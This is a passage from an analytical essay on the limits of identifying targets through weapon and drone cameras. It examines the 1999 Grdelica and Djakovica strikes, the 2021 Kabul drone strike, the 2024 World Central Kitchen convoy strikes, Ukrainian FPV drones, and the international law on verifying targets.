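Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the committee a technical analysis of the video, argued that the operator had much more time to react than NATO claimed. He also thought that the aircraft was a two-seat F-15E, that a weapon systems officer had guided the bomb instead of the pilot, and that the officer had aimed at the train on purpose. The committee replied that even by Wenz's timing, the operator probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It considered a deliberate attack unlikely because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only when the bomb was already in flight.

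Seven seconds is very little time for someone concentrating on the crosshairs, though it might be enough for someone who is watching for trains and has already chosen a safe place to send the bomb. The Navy crews in the 1979 ship experiment needed about four seconds just to inspect a ship, even though they were expecting to see one.

The second bomb is harder to explain as a failure to see. Clark said the pilot realised that he had hit the train, but believed he still had to destroy the bridge. He circled back and aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one the train had come from. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and the train had slid forward, so the second bomb hit the train too.

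Clark called the bridge "a relatively long bridge", but Wenz estimated its length at only 50 metres. If Wenz was right, the operator moved the aim point by less than the length of the train when he shifted it to the other end. He couldn't see exactly where the carriages were, but he knew that a damaged train was on or near a short bridge. Waiting for the smoke to clear would have given him a better picture, and Clark gave no reason in his account why the bridge had to be destroyed immediately.

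The committee decided that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the first bomb did not justify a criminal investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the second bomb showed an element of recklessness, but they agreed not to recommend an investigation of that either. Amnesty International concluded that NATO should have suspended the attack once it was clear that the first bomb had struck civilians. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee did not interview the people who directed or carried out the bombing, so its findings about what the operator saw and intended rest on limited evidence.

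### Tractors and army vehicles near Djakovica

Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles carrying Kosovo Albanian refugees near Djakovica. The pilots had no seeker video to judge from, because they dropped laser-guided bombs, which follow a laser spot and don't send back a picture. NATO said the pilots had judged the vehicles with the naked eye from about 15,000 feet, a height that kept them above Yugoslav air defences. Their aircraft also recorded video of the attacks, probably through targeting pods.

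NATO's first account of the attack was too simple. The day after the attack, Shea said that a pilot had seen burning villages and made several passes over a convoy before bombing its lead vehicle (RFE/RL, 1999). Brigadier General Dan Leaf then spent five days assembling the evidence and reported that several aircraft had attacked two separate groups of targets. The Independent's *War in the Balkans* printed extracts from his briefing.

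At about 10.30, an F-16 pilot, call sign Bear 21, watched a vehicle leave a burning house and drive to the next one, which then burst into flames. People ran out, got into the vehicle and drove on to another house. The pilot concluded that they were setting the fires and bombed the vehicle. He relied on the people's behavior as well as the vehicle's shape, which gave him better evidence than a single look from that height could. Sloyan argues in *The Fog of War* that Clark's staff wrongly blamed this pilot for the refugees' deaths.

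The worse mistake came later, southeast of the town, where another F-16 pilot found a convoy of more than 100 vehicles. About 20 vehicles at the front looked alike in shape and colour and kept a steady speed and spacing, as military vehicles do. After a long discussion, the crew of an airborne command aircraft told him, "We have just received word that this is a VJ convoy", meaning the Yugoslav army. His first bomb landed at 12.19.

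From 15,000 feet, the pilots could see very little of an individual vehicle. A person with good eyesight can separate lines about one arcminute apart, which is 1.3 metres at that distance. A tractor two metres wide, directly below the aircraft, would span about three-quarters of a cycle. By the usual criteria, that gives an even chance of detecting it, but recognising it as a tractor would take about 3 cycles. The pilots could see the convoy's colour and movement much better than the shapes of its vehicles, so they judged it mostly by its pattern. Refugees driving slowly along one road in similar farm vehicles could produce much the same pattern.

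When Leaf reviewed the tapes with the pilots, they all agreed that the vehicles might be tractors, but the pilots insisted that they had looked military to the naked eye. Both can be true, because the camera may have recorded details that a pilot flying alone at several hundred miles an hour had no time to examine on a cockpit screen. Leaf added that the vehicles were moving quite fast and that Serb forces reportedly used civilian vehicles too, so even a clear view of a tractor might not have shown whether it was a military target.

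The Independent's *The convoy massacre* noted that NATO had not denied reports that British Harrier pilots had seen civilian vehicles in one of the convoys. One source said the information might have gone to the command aircraft instead of directly to the F-16s. The ICTY committee examined a stronger allegation, that a pilot had been warned of the civilian vehicles and then ordered to attack anyway, and found no other source to confirm it.

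The committee thought the crews could have benefited from an earlier look at lower altitude, but found no recklessness serious enough for criminal charges. It credited them with stopping "as soon as" they became aware of civilians. But in its own chronology, someone expressed doubt at about 12.40 that Serb forces travelled in convoys of that size. An F-16 dropped three bombs between 12.35 and 12.45, and the order to suspend the attack came at about 13.00. The doubt didn't mean that anyone knew the convoy carried civilians, but it would have been a good reason to stop and look again.

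Human Rights Watch, which the committee quotes, concluded that NATO had assumed its targets were military instead of positively identifying them. That criticism is fair for the main attack. The pilots had up to half an hour to examine the convoy, but they were so far away that more time could add little detail.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

The American team that attacked a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul in August 2021 had a drone overhead for eight hours. Days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at the airport, where the United States was completing its withdrawal. According to The Post Millennial, the team believed the car matched intelligence about another imminent attack and that they had to stop it before it got closer to the airport.

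The driver was Zemerai Ahmadi, an aid worker. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike team based in Qatar mistook him for a threat and followed him around the city. The missile hit his car at his family's home and killed him, two other men and seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, investigated the strike. His team interviewed 29 people and reviewed the information the strike team had used. In Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), Said attributes the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

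Watching a person for longer helps only if the watcher sees things that an attacker would do and an innocent person would not. An aid worker may stop at several buildings, collect colleagues and load heavy objects into his car, and so may an attacker. Suppose the odds that a driver is an attacker start at one to 20, and the team sees ten actions that are each as likely for an innocent driver as for an attacker. The odds should stay at one to 20. But if the team treats each action as one and a half times as likely for an attacker, the odds rise to almost three to one. Eight hours of video can therefore make a team much more confident without giving it any evidence.

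The team also missed a child in the video. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the child was visible in the compound two minutes before the launch, and Said was certain that nobody on the team had noticed. Two minutes is much longer than the seconds available at Grdelica, so the speed of the attack doesn't fully explain why the team missed the child.

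A child is easier to find in a recording when the viewer already knows that children died. Said acknowledged this advantage in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, saying that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to digest "in a matter of hours". The team also had to keep watching the car and prepare the attack. Still, checking for civilians was one of the main purposes of the video. Assigning one person only to look for civilians might have helped, though that person might also have missed the child.

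Said, the Pentagon investigator, called the Kabul drone strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he blames a breakdown in a process involving many people rather than any one person's conduct. His full report is classified, so outsiders can't check which actions the team misread or how strong the original intelligence was. The Intercept (2021) argued that the strike showed how thin the evidence for such attacks often is.

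Said repeatedly described the Kabul strike as unique because the team was working quickly and under a serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* replies that his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole program. The threat and the deadline were unusual, but drone surveillance teams routinely infer what strangers intend from their movements, so other teams could make the same kind of error even with more time.

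### Three aid vehicles in Gaza

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American charity that was delivering food in Gaza. Mark Binskin, a retired head of the Australian armed forces, reviewed Israel's response for the Australian Government and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. His findings are in the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

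The charity had given the Israeli military details of its vehicles, staff and route. The vehicles were escorting about eight hired trucks to a warehouse when a local guard on top of one truck fired into the air. The drone operator saw this clearly, and the officer who directed the brigade's fire thought it looked like a hijacking by Hamas, the armed group Israel was fighting.

Over about ten minutes at the warehouse, the operator saw 15 to 20 people around the escort vehicles, including two to four with guns. As people got into the vehicles to leave, an operator thought he saw one of the charity's drivers put a gun in the front of a vehicle. Nobody in the three vehicles was armed, and Israeli investigators who studied the video the next morning acknowledged that he had been mistaken.

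The vehicles had stickers of the charity's logo on their roofs. The Israeli inquiry found that the operators could not see the stickers at night. In *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision* (2024), published the day after the attack, Bellingcat wrote that the markings were probably visible, but that this depended on the drone's camera. The charity still says that the military had "full visual clarity" of its marked vehicles.

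The inquiry's finding is plausible, because a printed logo may not appear in a thermal picture. Binskin saw better video than the grainy clip that Israel had shown foreign officials, and he didn't dispute the finding. But the markings would have mattered less if the brigade had known whose vehicles it was looking at. The plan for the convoy's movements was in an annex that did not reach the brigade or the drone operators, although other parts of the same command had it.

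The brigade tried to find out more by reporting armed men on the convoy to the Israeli office that coordinates aid in Gaza. The office couldn't reach the convoy directly, so it contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which eventually texted an employee at the warehouse. The employee replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges apparently continued after the missiles hit. A direct radio link to the convoy might have prevented the attack, even without a clearer picture from the drone.

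The three strikes were about two minutes apart, between 11.09 and 11.13 p.m. Survivors of the first moved to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second moved to the third. Israeli rules required the brigade to identify its target again before each new strike, but it did not. Binskin concluded that the first strike, which probably killed one person, resulted from a misidentification and a failure to follow the intent of a commander's instructions. The breach of the rules led to the other six deaths.

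Israel dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others. In August 2026, its chief military prosecutor decided against a criminal investigation, finding serious failures but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026) summarises the military's latest account, in which several people at the warehouse were wrongly identified as armed and the vehicles then left their agreed route. Binskin had already concluded that the change of route played no part, because the brigade had decided to attack before the vehicles turned south.

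Britain, Australia and Canada condemned the prosecutor's decision (The Irish Times, *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision*, 2026). A Guardian investigation the following month, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *‘Guilt by association’*, also challenged the explanation that a few officers had made specific mistakes. Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, told the newspaper that the aid workers had become targets by mixing with armed men he took for Hamas. When asked, he said the armed men "certainly" made the whole convoy a target. He was applying a practice called "incrimination", which allows officers to treat people as enemies because of who they are with.

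If that is how the brigade decided, a perfect picture might not have saved the aid workers. An operator could have seen that they were unarmed and still counted them as targets because they had stood near someone armed. The guards may not have belonged to Hamas. The Guardian calls the assumption that they did groundless, though Binskin could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards with links to the group.

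Israeli officers disagreed about what the rules allowed. One officer familiar with the attack guessed that 99 percent of officers would have carried out the first strike and 80 percent the third. Another, who had worked on the military's own investigation, said the supposed gun might have justified the first strike but not the others. Once unarmed people had climbed out of the first vehicle, he argued, "you don't know whom you're striking". His view of the later strikes is more convincing, because the video was showing the brigade new evidence that didn't fit its theory.

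Mendel also said his unit had received praise for earlier strikes on suspected Hamas attempts to take over aid. In his view, the only real difference this time was that foreigners had died. If he is right, similar attacks on Palestinians may not have led to a comparable inquiry.

### When someone stopped an attack

The end of the Djakovica attack comes closest, among these cases, to showing a picture that led someone to hold fire. At 12.58, the command centre in Italy suspended the bombing and ordered new checks on the convoy. The Independent reports that an OA-10, a version of the A-10 used to find and observe targets, then discovered a mix of civilian and military vehicles, and NATO called off the attack. This second look, from a different aircraft, corrected a judgement that several pilots had shared for about 40 minutes. The newspaper credits "more sophisticated reconnaissance" but doesn't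 say whether the pilot used a screen or his own eyes.

NATO also changed its rules. According to a NATO officer quoted by Human Rights Watch, the air commander ordered pilots not to attack military vehicles that were mixed with civilian ones. The date of the order is unclear. A pilot following this rule doesn't have to identify every vehicle in a convoy, because recognising one family on a tractor is enough to stop the attack.

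In Gaza, too, commanders twice decided not to fire. While the charity's vehicles were parked outside the warehouse, the brigade asked for permission to attack them. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around aid convoys that night. The video helped by showing where the vehicles were, but nobody had recognised the people beside them as aid workers. When the vehicles drove away from the trucks, the brigade's staff decided that the order no longer applied to them.

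The other decision was about the guards. Their vehicle left the warehouse at the same time and drove north, and one of the drones followed it for about three minutes. Up to four armed men got out at another warehouse and went inside. The Israelis had stopped targeting them because there wasn't time to attack before they reached the building.

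## Have better sensors and small drones removed the limits?

Detectors now have many more picture elements than those in the seekers of the 1970s and early 1980s, and better stabilisation holds the view steady on a shaking aircraft. Digital displays let a pilot enlarge part of the picture or sharpen its edges. The Sniper pod on the American F-15E contains an infrared camera, a television camera, software that follows objects in the picture, and lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs (Buck, Davies and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Fidelity for Tactical Training within the Live-Virtual Constructive Environment*).

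Small aircraft now carry very good cameras too. Hunder, a Reuters journalist, reports that the camera on the Shark, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, can sometimes show lettering on clothes clearly enough to read from 2 km above the ground. If the letters are ten centimetres high and a reader needs ten lines to make them out, each line covers one centimetre. At the same distance, each line of the imaginary 250-line seeker from the earlier example, with its 1.5-degree view, covers 21 centimetres. But at one centimetre per line, a picture 1,920 lines wide would cover only 19 metres of ground.

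### Where the extra resolution goes

Suppose a designer doubles the imaginary seeker's resolution to 500 lines. The cycle formula implies that the designer can use the extra lines to identify a tank from twice as far away, cover twice the angle, or make the operator more certain at the old range.

| Use of the extra lines | Field of view | Range | Ground width | Cycles on the tank | Chance of identifying the model |
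|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (250 lines) | 1.5° | 1.8 km | 48 m | 6 | 50% |
| Range | 1.5° | 3.7 km | 96 m | 6 | 50% |
| Width | 3° | 1.8 km | 96 m | 6 | 50% |
| Certainty | 1.5° | 1.8 km | 48 m | 12 | 94% |

Armies have good reason to use a better seeker to attack from longer range, which keeps the aircraft farther from enemy fire. But a pilot who attacks from that range is no more certain of the target than a pilot with the old seeker was at half the distance.

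At 5.5 km, doubling the resolution raises the chance of recognising a tank from 22 to 74 percent, but the chance of identifying its model only from 4 to 22 percent. A 90 percent chance of identifying the model would take about 1,300 lines across the same 1.5 degrees, or about 28 times as many pixels as the original if the picture kept its proportions.

In practice, the gain is often smaller. If haze removes half of a target's contrast over 1.8 km, it removes three-quarters over 3.7 km. Vibration of a hundredth of a degree smears the view across about two lines of the 250-line picture and more than three of the 500-line one, so the sharper camera needs better stabilisation to be worth having. The pilot of a shaking aircraft would also need a screen about ten inches wide to see all 500 lines.

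### Pods that point missiles, and weapons that send pictures back

A pilot can examine a target in a pod's sharper picture and then have the aircraft point the missile's seeker at the same place. This works only if the pod and the seeker end up on the same object. A half-degree error between them is 48 metres at 5.5 km, which could be the gap between two tanks in a column. The pilot might then identify one tank in the pod and lock the missile onto its neighbour.

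Laser guidance avoids this problem because the pilot doesn't have to find the target again in a second picture, though the pod has to keep its laser on the target.

A data link helps by letting a person watch the seeker's picture as the weapon approaches the target. With the 250-line seeker on a weapon flying at 250 metres per second, the operator has an even chance of identifying a tank about seven seconds before impact, and a 90 percent chance about four seconds before. The operator can act on this only if the weapon can still turn and there is somewhere safe to send it. At the Grdelica bridge, the operator had a live picture, but he was concentrating on his aim point when the train appeared.

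Loitering munitions can circle over an area before they attack, which gives the operator more time to look. Someone still has to decide when they have seen enough, and the video link has to last until then.

### Eighteen aircrew and a modern pod

In July 2020, Buck and colleagues tested how well aircrew could identify targets through a Sniper pod. The 18 participants were current or former pilots and weapon system officers who averaged just over 2,600 hours in tactical aircraft. COVID restrictions prevented the researchers from recruiting Air Force crews, so all 18 were employees of Boeing, which makes the F-15E.

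The researchers wanted to find out how realistic computer-generated targets need to be for training. They put a real pod in a laboratory window facing an airfield in St. Louis and added artificial vehicles to its live video. "Fidelity" in the study means the realism of these vehicles, not the pod's resolution. The simplest vehicles had plain shapes, the middle ones had more detailed shapes, and the most realistic also imitated how a vehicle looks in infrared.

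Each person completed 15 trials, searching for and identifying five vehicles in each. The nine possible vehicles included a car, a Scud launcher, and the same small truck with and without a gun. Average accuracy was at least 97 percent at every level of realism, or no more than about 13 mistakes in 450 answers.

This result is much better than the Navy crews' result with model ships, probably because the sensors were better and the task was easier. The crews had time to study the possible vehicles beforehand, and the vehicles stood still. Buck and colleagues thought the pod's low position had probably helped raise the scores, and acknowledged that this limited their conclusions. An experiment can't show which conditions make identification harder when people get nearly everything right.

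The crews took an average of 37 seconds to deal with five vehicles in the middle version and 45 seconds with the most realistic vehicles, or about seven and nine seconds per vehicle. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the infrared effects probably slowed the crews by making the vehicles blend in with the real objects around them, as vehicles often do in real thermal pictures.

As in the Army's friend-or-foe tests, each vehicle's side depended on its type. Cars, jeeps and lorries were friendly, while the American-designed Humvee was a threat.

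In a second test, the crews used radar to point the pod at up to eight aircraft and had to tell Russian fighters from American ones. Accuracy fell in the harder scenarios but didn't change significantly with the realism of the targets. The crews still felt sure of their performance more often with the middle version, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, as in the Navy's ship tests.

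### A camera that flies up to the target

Small drones offer a different way around the range limit. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone using the live picture from its camera, and in an attack usually steers it into the target, where it explodes. Other small drones drop explosives and fly home. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reports in *Deadly Drones* (2025) that these drones can operate about 30 km from their pilots and fly faster than 100 km/h. Ukraine's defence ministry bought 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, up from thousands in 2023.

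Identification depends on the camera's distance from the target, not the pilot's. Human Rights Watch describes drone operators attacking people in the city of Kherson from up to 25 km away. The drones' cameras might be only tens of metres from those people, far closer than a Maverick pilot would normally get to a tank.

A cheap FPV camera needs that advantage because it usually has a wide view, so that the pilot can avoid trees and wires as well as find the target. A hypothetical camera that resolves 500 lines across 100 degrees would show about 0.14 cycles per milliradian, one thirty-third of the detail that the 250-line missile seeker shows in its narrow view. The table gives the distances at which half of observers would succeed with this camera, calculated with the same N50 values as before.

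| Task | Tank, 2.3 m high | Person, 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 440 m | 48 m |
| Recognition | 110 m | 19 m |
| Identification | 55 m | 9 m |

At 100 km/h, the drone flies the last 110 metres in four seconds and the last 55 in two. A pilot diving straight at a tank may therefore get a good look at it only when there is almost no time left to turn away.

Many small drones, though, can slow down or hover instead of diving straight in, and a quadcopter that drops explosives can watch someone for minutes. Cameras also vary widely. According to *Deadly Drones*, most short-range drones in Ukraine have high-resolution cameras. But RealClearWire (2024) reported that at realistic distances in daylight, cheap commercial drones could usually show soldiers only if they were moving. Movement shows that someone is there, but not whether that person is a soldier.

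### When the picture breaks up

The picture also has to reach the pilot. Many low-cost drones send analogue video by radio, which gets noisier as the signal weakens. The pilot sees speckles and torn lines, but can often still see enough to fly. Digital video usually stays sharp for longer, then freezes or breaks into blocks. With both types, fine details such as a marking on a door disappear well before the vehicle's outline.

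The video signal often fails when the drone is closest to its target, which is when the picture would show the pilot the most. A drone high in the air has a clear path to its pilot, but as it descends, hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the earth block the radio waves. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* (2024) calls this the "radio horizon" and says that it causes signal loss during the final dive. Enemy transmitters can also jam the signal by drowning out the drone's radio.

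Some drones avoid this by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video. Euromaidan Press describes a Russian one from March 2024 with a 10-km coil. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the picture stays clear as the drone descends. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both sides turned to making more of these drones after having trouble with machine-learning ones in 2024 and early 2025. The pilot can see everything the camera shows until impact, but a cheap camera will still show little from several hundred metres away.

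### Locking on before the link fails

A terminal lock-on module can also help with signal loss. The pilot picks an object in the picture while the link still works, and software steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. Like the Maverick's lock, the software follows a patch of the picture regardless of what the patch shows.

Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who used such a system to attack a target 20 km away and said he could not have hit it otherwise. Reuters calls the target "what appeared to be a Russian tank". That wording fairly describes what a journalist can know about such an attack, and it may also describe what the pilot knew.

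How much a pilot can make out before lock-on depends heavily on the distance to the target. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that a Ukrainian module called the TFL-1 guides a drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. At 400 metres, the imaginary FPV camera puts only 0.8 cycles across a tank, which would give a pilot a 58 percent chance of detecting the tank and a 2 percent chance of recognising it as one. A camera with four times the detail, such as 1,000 lines across 50 degrees, would raise the chance of recognition to 58 percent, but the chance of identifying the model would be only 14 percent. Even that camera would put less than one cycle across a person standing beside the tank.

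A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 14 seconds to cover 400 metres, long enough for someone to walk 20 metres towards the target. If the link holds, the pilot can watch the picture improve and may be able to call off the attack. If the link fails, nobody sees the camera's clearest view of the target.

The pilot may know much more than this picture shows. A reconnaissance drone with a better camera may have followed the vehicle for an hour, and its crew may be telling the pilot where to look. The main danger is then that the pilot picks the wrong vehicle, particularly on a road with several.

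Supporters of the modules mostly talk about hitting targets. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* quotes a Ukrainian known as "Magyar", who says that such software fixes the main cause of failed attacks and puts beginners on a level with experienced pilots. It may do that for steering, but it would not make beginners better at recognising vehicles, which American soldiers did badly even after days of lessons.

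RBC-Ukraine also reports that the first ten launches with the TFL-1 all hit their designated targets. This is promising, but a system that hits only 75 percent of the time would hit all ten targets in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. "Designated" also means only that the pilot picked the target, not that the pilot identified it correctly. Teledyne FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* claims that the company's product can find a target again after something has completely hidden it, and that it gives a "substantially higher strike probability". The company is advertising its own product, and a high strike probability is not evidence that the drone found the same vehicle again.

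Independent accounts are more cautious. The War Zone considered early claims about "automated" Ukrainian drones a bit overblown, because the videos seemed to show an autopilot holding the drone's course after the link weakened. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle and then turned away at the last moment. Jajcay (2025), who served for six months on an attack drone team in Ukraine, criticised FPV drones in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*.

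Makers are also trying to automate more of the process. Khomenko's *Ukraine's New UB60D Drone Can Lock Onto Targets Without Pilot Input* describes a drone with automatic terminal guidance that a Ukrainian company presented in 2026. If the software does choose the object itself, having a pilot watch the picture no longer protects against a wrong choice at that stage.

### Live video and civilian deaths

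The clearer and closer pictures from small drones have not been enough to protect civilians. *Deadly Drones* argues that live video should, in principle, help operators check whether a target is military. But the UN mission found that from February 2022 to April 2025, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635. Most of the casualties came in the last year of that period, as both armies used many more drones.

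Civilian casualties from short-range drones have kept rising. In July 2026, the drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710, the most the mission had recorded in any month, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. In October they killed 68 and injured 380, which was 19 percent of that month's civilian casualties, the mission reports in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). These figures can't give an error rate either, because nobody outside the two armies knows how many attacks the armies make.

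Some of the casualties may be mistakes. In Kherson region, people in uniform have driven unmarked cars that look just like civilian ones, and Russian soldiers on the other side of the river have used civilian clothes and cars. An operator could see such a car clearly and still not know who was inside. *Deadly Drones* stresses that this doesn't excuse attacking without further checks.

Operators may also assume, without checking, that any man near the front is a soldier. About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, compared with the usual 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in Kherson region. The UN mission thinks this assumption may explain the difference, which is plausible. The difference could also arise because drones often hit people outdoors or in cars, while shells and bombs also hit people at home. If men in these towns spend more time outside,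 drones would hit more of them even if operators ignored sex.

Many other attacks are hard to explain as mistakes. *Deadly Drones* describes drones following buses on their regular routes in Kherson and dropping explosives through their roof ventilation windows. An operator who can see well enough to hit that window can also see that the vehicle is a bus. In October 2024, a 68-year-old man in Antonivka, near Kherson, noticed a drone following his car and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age, then raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him, and he survived with injuries.

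A separate UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, drew a stronger conclusion from such cases. In *They are hunting us* (2025), it found that drone operators attacking people in Kherson province could clearly see their victims, who were visibly civilian. The commission examined more than 300 videos of drone attacks there, established where 124 of them took place, and interviewed 91 people from the area. The videos came from Russian Telegram channels and showed the view from the attacking drones. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the commission found no soldiers or military equipment near the incidents it investigated.

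The channels also published threats, calling part of the area a "red zone" and saying in one July 2024 post that "any movement is a target". The commission concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians and committed murder as a crime against humanity. By September 2025 it had found similar attacks along more than 300 km of the Dnipro river, according to *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025), a United Nations press release.

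The videos are strong evidence of what those operators could see, because they are the operators' own pictures. They can't show what share of all attacks on civilians was deliberate. People linked to the Russian units chose which videos to publish, and they had little reason to post an attack in which the picture was too poor to make out the victim. The interviews with survivors only partly make up for this, since a person on the ground can't know what was on the operator's screen.

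A better camera would have helped an operator who mistook a farmer for a soldier, but it would only have made civilians easier to find for an operator who wanted to kill them. It would also make little difference if the operator had orders to attack anything that moved and never tried to identify who was there. In Global Issues' *Report reveals significant rise in civilian casualties and rights violations in Ukraine* (2025), Danielle Bell, the head of the UN monitoring mission, says the findings suggest a failure to distinguish and verify targets, "or worse, an intentional decision not to".

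Hürriyet Daily News' *UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries* notes that Russia and Ukraine both deny targeting civilians. There is much less evidence about Ukrainian operators than about Russian ones. The monitoring mission attributed 89 percent of the casualties up to April 2025 to Russian attacks in Ukrainian-held territory. The other 11 percent, 61 people killed and 282 injured, were in Russian-occupied territory, where drones also hit cars, buses and ambulances. The mission could not review Ukrainian drone footage because none was public. The commission could not confirm Russia's allegations against Ukraine because Russia did not cooperate with it.

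The UN's figures also leave out soldiers, so they can't show how often drones hit their own side. Armies rarely publicise such attacks, and a video of one would normally look just like a video of a successful strike. They are a clear risk because both armies use the same Soviet-designed tanks and many of the same civilian cars. A pilot who picks a vehicle from 400 metres away, just before the picture fails, would usually need someone else to tell them whose it was.

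## How much must a person know before choosing a target?

The law of war's main rule on checking targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything else with special protection. The law doesn't set a minimum number of cycles across a target or time for looking at it.

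*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A pilot under fire may therefore have to do less checking than a drone crew that can safely circle for an hour.

Attackers must base their decisions on information from all the sources reasonably available to them, not only the video. They must also try to get the information they lack and keep it up to date until the launch, and during the attack if they can. A pilot can therefore lawfully attack a vehicle that looks blurred on the screen if a controller and a recent briefing establish what it is. Even with a sharp picture, a pilot may break the rule by not making an easy radio call that would have revealed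 a mistake.

The duty continues after the decision to attack. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, the attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. A pilot can't do this with a launch-and-leave missile after launch. The ICRC argues that the rules may require someone using an autonomous weapon to choose a different one that lets a person intervene, if that is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. The same duty to choose weapons carefully applies to a pilot deciding between a launch-and-leave missile and one with a data link.

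### Checking the particular object

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is a military objective in law, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. Sari calls the last task individuation. He points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that the object a sensor has found is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

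For a weapon with an imaging seeker, other people can do much of the first three tasks before take-off, but the pilot usually has to do the last one by matching a shape on the screen to the briefing. The pilots who locked Mavericks onto the wrong buildings in June 1998 failed at this last task.

Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about the person's status. If they are in doubt about an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it isn't helping the enemy's military action. That presumption doesn't cover tanks, because they are military objectives by nature. The ICRC warns that trucks are much riskier targets, since soldiers may be using one truck while civilians flee in another of the same shape.

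Recognising the class of vehicle may therefore protect civilians more than identifying its exact model. If a pilot can reliably tell a tank from a farm vehicle, knowing whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-62 does little more to protect nearby farmers. The model matters more to allied soldiers, but Article 57 wasn't written to protect them from friendly fire. Armies rely on identification procedures and rules of engagement to do that.

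### Reasonable certainty and the American manual

The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but not ratified it. In practice, American forces have often used "reasonable certainty" as their standard. A card issued to American ground troops for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required positive identification before they fired, and defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The card gave no percentage, so two soldiers could honestly apply the standard differently.

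The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, last substantially revised on this point in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Earlier editions denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The change matters most for a pilot who has almost no information and can no longer treat an unexplained warm shape as a legitimate target. It helps less when the pilot has some evidence of a target, because "indicates" doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

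The manual's test for a decision is whether people acted in good faith on the information they had at the time. According to Sari, the manual also calls for attackers to check how accurate and reliable that information is, and to confirm that the target is the intended one. A pilot who never considers whether a briefing is out of date therefore can't rely on good faith alone.

### Human selection as a boundary

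Policies on autonomous weapons use a simpler test, which is whether a person selected the target. The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, and Sari's working paper *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) still cites the version of 25 January 2023. Under that version, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator is a person who operates a weapon or the platform that carries it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

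The software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and guide the weapon at the end of its flight, provided that the operator still selects the target. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles like the Maverick, and would normally include a small drone that follows an object picked by its pilot. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the approval from senior officials that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before use.

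The directive also treats some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous. Their crews must use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. To do this, a crew would need to know what else might be in the seeker's view at that moment.

The ICRC similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, and says that locking onto "pre-defined targets" does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Sari gives the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb as an example of a weapon that does select targets itself. In its automatic recognition mode, the bomb compares images from its nose camera with types of target it has been trained to recognise. People decide beforehand which types are military objectives, but the software determines whether a particular object belongs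 to one of those types.

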